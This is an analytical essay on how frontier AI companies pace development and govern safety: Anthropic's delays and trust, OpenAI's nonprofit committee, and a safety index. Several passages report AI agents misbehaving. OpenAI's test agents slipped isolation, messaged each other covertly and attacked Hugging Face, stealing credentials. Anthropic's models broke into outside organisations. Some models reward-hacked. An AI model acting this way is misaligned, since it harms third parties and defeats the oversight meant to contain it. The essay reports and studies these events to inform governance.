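Amodei rejected the earlier calls for a pause that began in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can act and deceive, he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

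1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

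Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not slow it much. Amodei argued that coordination would let companies take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. His argument fits the race models.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had spent weeks discussing the need for pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well, and by early December the company had allowed at least some form of this, Zvi reports in *AI #197*. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

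Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too much government intervention, while others thought his proposals weren't cautious enough. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies. Alberto mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Olle Häggström compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop.

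Executives' claims that rivals force them to hurry are plausible, but they are also a convenient excuse. Independent experts share the worry about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons before revising their answers. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale of 1 to 5. Competition between developers or states averaged 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating.

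On average, they put the chance that this competition would lead to catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent if nobody took extra precautions. They gave five risks, including dangerous capabilities, more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards, but competition was no longer one of them. They seem to have thought competition was one of the easier dangers to reduce.

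A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, a sum far below the value of several AI companies. The researchers describe the figures as averages of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The category also covers rivalry between countries, so the survey can't separate the effect of the profit motive from national ambition.

### Anthropic delays its next model

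Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic had also postponed its staff's full use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It used the time to move people to security work, and said they had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

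The November delay was voluntary, and Amodei said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had caused it. But it followed months of alarming events. After finding that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, Anthropic had stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. In his September essay, Amodei had also urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

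Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was among those who presented the delay as news. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account, says that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. Such a disclosure makes the delay easier to believe, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

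The critic still has a point that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have been working inside the company and might be able to check. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

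The longest delay in this period came earlier. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of its several-month lead by doing so. The table compares the main cases.

| Developer and date | What it gave up | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o | Permanently, after three days in use | Public complaints |
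| Anthropic, February 2026 | General release of Mythos | About four months | Its own judgement |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning and its largest planned run | At least two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | External hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| Meta, by September 2026 | The launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Its own judgement |
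| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its best models | At most eight weeks | Agents evading restrictions |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Three to seven weeks, until its successor | Its own tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of pre-training | At least six weeks | Its own judgement |

None of these companies stopped because of a law. The closest case came in June, when the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic also lost income when it forfeited a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The Future of Life Institute reports both events, and also that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed their positions between 2024 and 2026.

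These cases suggest that companies will accept delays of weeks or a few months when they are frightened or comfortably ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that profit always wins. Anthropic waited longest when it believed it had a lead of several months, which is consistent with its February policy. No leading developer is yet known to have waited long enough for a rival to pull clearly ahead.

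### What fourteen days would buy

Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the shorter wait and revised his comparison from 50 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

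The actual delay is shorter than even these totals, because researchers keep working while they wait. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If progress fell to half its speed for 14 days, the company would lose about a week. It would lose less if, as is likely, its staff kept using the previous model. The delay would be longer if new models came to do nearly all the research, because progress would slow much more without them.

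Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The same experiment can often serve both safety and commercial purposes, for example by making a model better at following instructions. A legal waiting period would need someone else to decide what is exempt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends such small steps as part of a race to the top. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that rivals copy its practices to compete for staff. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Because this mechanism depends on competition for staff rather than customers, it could work even for safeguards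 that customers don't care about.

He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, one to the "top" and one to superintelligence. If the "top" is still far from safe, pulling others towards it does too little good to justify pulling them towards superintelligence. Zvi also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

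### How the safety index works

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of developers' conduct. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathers public documents and sends each company a survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade companies in the domains they know best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decides how to weight the indicators. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

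| | Ownership in June 2026 | Country of owner | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | United States | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | PBC | United States | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | United States | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled | United States | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Listed | China | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
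| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | China | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | Founder-controlled | United States | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | Founder-controlled | China | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Private, with outside investors | France | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or companies may score better because the experts know more about them. The institute acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. One of its indicators is whether a company answered the survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which a company could oppose for reasons other than carelessness.

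The best company got a C+, and none got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The experts considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or any pause that followed it.

Gray Swan's tests are a useful check because they measure how models behave, regardless of what developers disclose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking, which matches the index. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts only 2.3 per cent of the time. A developer's rank can therefore depend a good deal on which model and which fault the testers choose.

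### Whether ownership explains the difference

The two PBCs came first and second in the index. If legal form had nothing to do with the scores, and any two of the nine companies were equally likely to take those places, the PBCs would do so by chance one time in 36. That comparison includes three Chinese companies, which work under different laws and disclosure customs, and Mistral, which is much smaller than the leaders. Among only the five American-owned developers, the chance is one in ten, which is weaker evidence that legal form matters.

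The two PBCs also aren't really separate cases, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. People who worry about safety are more likely to choose an unusual legal structure, so their companies might have scored just as well if they had been ordinary corporations.

Ownership structure also counts towards a company's score, because one of the index's four governance indicators is whether that structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Without the governance domain, the published letter grades in the other five average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, but the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a division of an ordinary listed company, is too small to mean much.

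The other categories don't predict scores well either. Meta and DeepSeek are both founder-controlled, yet Meta's score is nearly three times as high. Two of the Chinese companies scored higher than xAI and Mistral.

Broken promises are even less connected to ownership. Of the four companies that weakened their pledges to pause, two are public benefit corporations and two are ordinary companies or belong to one. A simple count of broken pledges would also make developers that never promised to pause look the most reliable, because they had no pledge to break.

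Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by scoring sixteen companies on promises they had all made. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft. But these scores also depend on what companies disclose, and a company that protects its weights well may have good reasons not to explain how.

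A better test would be to follow companies through a change of ownership, as Gupta and colleagues did with nursing homes. Anthropic's move to the stock market in November 2026 is such a change. But Anthropic is only one company, while Gupta and colleagues had many homes to compare, and the technology, law and competition in its industry are all changing at the same time.

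## OpenAI and its nonprofit's control over safety decisions

OpenAI has changed its ownership structure twice since its founding in 2015, both times to raise money from investors. Each time it promised that its mission would still come before investors' profits, at least on safety. Its record is therefore a test of how well a developer keeps such a promise as the money at stake grows.

### A charity with investors

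OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation, funded by donations, that aimed to make powerful AI widely available. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

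Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Employees moved to the subsidiary and received equity. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their returns at up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit was entitled to everything above the cap and would also control any AGI the company built.

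The cap on returns could make investors less keen on extreme risks. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 100 times their money, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 1,000 times and an even chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth 500 times their money on average, so they prefer it. With a cap of 100, it is worth only 50 times, so they prefer the cautious plan. But the cap makes no difference when the possible returns are below it. An even chance of 20 times their money is still worth more on average than a certain 5 times. The main protection was the nonprofit's board, which could overrule or replace the company's managers.

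### The board dismisses Altman

The board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with its members. One former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board reinstated Altman. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and most of their replacements were senior figures from government and the technology industry.

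*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the reversal to the power of employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders". OpenAI's employees owned equity in the company, and Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier. OpenAI had set up its board so that shareholders could not vote the directors out, but the board still needed researchers to run the company.

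This explanation is plausible, but the episode involved more than a conflict between profit and safety. The board publicly complained about Altman's honesty, not about a dangerous product, and employees may have backed him because they trusted him more than they trusted the board, which had explained very little. Stopping one release may also be easier than replacing a chief executive, because it doesn't require employees to work for someone new.

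### The fight over the restructuring

By the end of 2024, OpenAI wanted to remove the caps on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control. Under the plan it announced that December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were already examining its plans. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect the charity's assets. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a change that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributes to pressure from her and Bonta. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent on 15 May,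 OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions".

In September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission obliged it to make AI safe and that they would enforce this obligation, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). In October they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for concessions. The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan.

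| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

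The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. It will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. The stake itself has a similar effect, because each $100 billion added to the company's value gives the nonprofit another $26 billion to spend on good causes, and a director could sincerely regard that as progress towards the mission.

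Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he asked the court to reverse the restructuring, remove both men and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. In May 2026 an advisory jury found after about 90 minutes of deliberation that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed.

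Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI broke its promises to him. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company OpenAI formed in partnership with Microsoft, since it had made the nonprofit much richer. A charity that refused investors might have kept its principles but had very little influence over AI.

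### What the attorneys general obtained

California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms, and Delaware obtained very similar ones:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps these powers for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.
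- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains part of the nonprofit. It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

These terms are stronger than the ordinary law on PBCs, which lets directors balance the public benefit against profit and allows only shareholders to sue over that balance. OpenAI's directors can still strike that balance on other matters, as Ebrahim (2026) explains, but not on safety. A state can take OpenAI to court for breaking the agreement, and neither side can end it without the other's consent.

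The mission-only rule restricts the reasons directors may consider, but it doesn't limit how much risk they may accept. In the earlier example, two months of extra tests would prevent $0.5 billion in accidents but lose the company $1 billion in business, so a company that weighed the two would release the model. Under OpenAI's rule, directors must ignore the $1 billion, so they should wait. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and people lose something when a useful model is delayed. If directors think a two-month delay would lose the public more than $0.5 billion, they can still approve the release.

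Directors could still take revenue into account by arguing that the company needs it to pay for safety research or to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The agreement does not clearly forbid this argument. Directors may also believe that wide release itself makes AI safer. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed with them could approve a release for the sake of the mission without considering shareholders.

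*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy page, accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The agreement defines the company's mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere shouldn't change directors' duties.

The agreement also preserved an unusual promise in OpenAI's charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping this promise would remove one competitor from the race at its most dangerous stage. The company must publish the charter and use it as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

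### The people who would have to refuse

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every nonprofit director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI what would keep the nonprofit independent and received no reply.

In principle, the overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards should not matter for safety decisions, because directors must put the mission first on both. On other questions, the same people owe a duty to humanity as nonprofit directors and to shareholders as company directors. They also help decide which questions count as safety. A director reluctant to stop a profitable project could sincerely classify a problem with it as an engineering fault or a matter of cost.

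The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

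*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven nonprofit directors still serve on both boards. It may not satisfy California's wording, which refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director." If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a new director doesn't meet the requirement. Delaware asked only for two directors who were not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets that requirement.

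Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His personal estimate of this risk, which did not come from a model, was roughly 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He said his decision to join the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the committee took the danger.

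Two other recent appointments are less reassuring. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A majority of the company's directors must be independent. The agreement rules out employees and managers but otherwise lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

The SSC's members all have other jobs, and there is no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive by September 2026, and its known recruits worked on grants and general operations. During Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

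The nonprofit could change this. The company has to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. So if the committee lacks investigators, the most likely reasons are that its members haven't asked for any or that the directors they share with the company haven't insisted.

The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear, because neither agreement defines "safety and security". California's agreement refers to a September 2024 resolution and to a contract between the nonprofit and the company, but OpenAI has published neither. Releasing a new model is clearly a safety decision, but it is less clear whether the committee must approve a contract with the Pentagon, a campaign against a safety law, or a decision to restart a test after a security problem.

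### Two requested delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

OpenAI's safety committee therefore does more than approve what managers want. But Kolter did not give enough detail to show whether the delays were expensive. A company loses little by waiting three days for another test, and managers may not object to a request that suits them. The most informative case would be one where the committee insisted on an expensive delay when managers wanted to release a model. Kolter's testimony doesn't show whether either of the two delays was like that.

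### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had removed the agents' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and relied on a sealed environment to keep them off the internet. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the following sequence of events, mostly from OpenAI's own reports.

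| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated exchange messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI notices but doesn't understand what it means. |
| 27 June | Staff connect suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advise that stopping them "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which also erases the message board. |
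| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests. The agents soon find another way to communicate. |
| 11–13 July | About 700 of some 1,200 agents take part in the attack, copying private code and stealing credentials. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were the attackers.

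Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for the world and says it shows that capable agents can now get around technical controls and cooperate in ways nobody intended. The company promised to isolate its tests better and invest more in stopping misbehaving agents, and it paused some of its training.

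The sequence is strong evidence of poor oversight but weaker evidence that the company put profit first. On 27 June and 7 July, people at OpenAI chose to continue tests that had already gone wrong. They may have been rushing to release the next model, or they may not have understood what they were seeing. Anthropic's and Meta's models also entered outside systems during tests, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI or its legal structure, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

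There is also no public sign that a director made either decision. The mission-only rule binds the company's directors and committee members. If an engineer decides at the weekend that a test can continue, the rule has no direct effect unless someone reports the problem to the board. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. The company has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

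The committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but that power would not have prevented this incident, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee may oversee development as well as deployment, so it could probably have demanded a safer test environment. To do that, it would have needed to know how the company ran its tests, which is hard for part-time directors without their own investigators.

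The committee got little help from OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI had promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework left safeguards for the most dangerous models to a later version, which OpenAI was supposed to write before any model reached that level. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as having critical hacking abilities without having published that version. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with promising new safeguards and slowing its training, but objects that it was writing its rules only after an accident.

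### California sues

On 16 November, Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to control it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint attributes these alleged failures to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details. The case relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, which apply to companies of any legal form.

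The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and warned the affected organisations. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without the details that OpenAI and Bonta dispute, because "losing control" could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack on another company.

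If Bonta proves his claim about OpenAI's culture, that would be much better evidence than the sequence of events alone that profit came first. A court can compel the company to produce internal messages, which might show whether anyone mentioned the cost of stopping the tests.

### The missing report and the stock market

The 2025 agreement gave the public one way to follow all this without a lawsuit, by requiring the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain listed what it should contain, including every time the SSC had delayed a model and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. No report seems to have been published since.

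OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and by September it was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers after the listing.

Shareholders already have some influence over the board because they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. However, they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the nonprofit can appoint replacements. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 per cent stake against a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. If new share sales reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15 per cent, the required support would fall to about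 78 per cent of the other shares.

A change to the committee's powers would attract less attention than a vote to remove directors. The agreement protects the committee's authority to stop a release and requires the company to give the committee an effective approval right. But the details of that right are in an unpublished contract between the company and the nonprofit, whose boards share nine members. If the two change the contract significantly, they have to tell Bonta but not the public.

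## Anthropic, its trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of Anthropic's directors. The trust can't stop the company from releasing a model, as a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can at OpenAI, so the directors it elects have to persuade the board. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its directors now also have to consider the share price.

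### How the trust came about

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public benefit against profit but have a lot of freedom in how they do so. In 2023 the company added the trust, which influences who those directors are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a class of stock, Class T, solely for the trust. This stock would let the trustees elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, and a majority within four years.

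The trust's designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. A sceptical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that nobody had publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune described a law paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

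The terms at the time of the listing are different. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. By that account, outside investors can't dissolve it alone, and any one founder can block the dissolution.

### Five kinds of share

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to file a prospectus (an S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus separates voting power from money. The table also draws on Zvi's close reading of the filing.

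| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Only to elect and remove the trust's directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain special matters | None |
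| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Almost none | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote however many new Class A shares Anthropic sells. The seven founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own ordinary shares at 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing, which would give the seven about 61 per cent if they all voted together.

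The Class F share protects Anthropic against the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder could not outvote the founders even by buying every Class A share on the market. But the founders are among the people with the most money at stake, and the Class F share doesn't stop them from putting profit first.

### The seventh director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. NPR reports that the trust appoints four directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News gives a more complicated account of the filing:

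- The trust elects three directors on its own.
- The other shareholders elect three, and the founders' 50.1 per cent decides the result.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

The two accounts are compatible if NPR counted the seventh seat as the trust's because the trust nominates the director. The filing's wording, that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board, leaves room for such an exception. Zvi also noticed that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest. The Associated Press version is therefore probably more exact. In that version, the trust has three secure votes out of seven and shares control of the fourth it needs for a majority.

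The founders' influence over the nominating committee depends on the trust's formal power. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires an independent nominating committee. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from that rule. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on the committee. A founder can therefore help decide who fills the seat that would turn the trust's apparent majority into an actual one.

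### If the trust's directors wanted a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The three directors the trust elects want two more months of tests, but the founders want to release the model now.

1. The trust can't order the delay. It doesn't manage the company and has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Its directors have to get the board to act.
2. The three directors elected with the founders' votes oppose the delay, which leaves the board split three to three. The seventh director decides.
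3. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trust could replace its own three directors, but they already agree with it. It can't remove the seventh unless the nominating committee consents.
4. If the seventh sides with the trust's directors, the board votes four to three for the delay. The founders can't use their 50.1 per cent to remove the trust's three directors. Their influence over the seventh seat is only a veto, so they can't use it to eject someone who has voted against them. A board majority can also normally replace the chief executive, which gives him a strong reason to comply.
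5. The founders can then try to dissolve the trust. All seven have to agree, so one founder who thinks the tests are worthwhile can end the attempt. If they do agree, they still need a majority of the shareholders' votes.

The result of the last step depends heavily on which votes count. If the Class F share counted as usual, its 50.1 per cent would be a majority by itself, and the shareholders' vote would be a formality. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees might ally to neutralise the trust, and Zvi also says that the two groups can overrule it together. This suggests that the founders need more than their special share. If only Class A shares counted, the founders would have about 22 per cent and need about 28 per cent more from staff and investors. The employees' Class E shares, which Zvi says depend almost entirely on how many shares staff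 have pledged to charity, could make that easier.

Employees may therefore decide whether the trust survives a serious dispute. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against a board that had tried to remove him. Anthropic's staff might do the same, although many joined because of its reputation for safety and might side with the trust if the dispute were about an obvious danger.

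A shareholder vote at a listed company would also be public and probably take weeks. In a dispute over a two-month delay, the tests might be nearly finished before the founders could win the vote. The power to dissolve the trust may matter more as a threat, because trustees who know the founders could use it may avoid electing directors who would provoke the founders into doing so.

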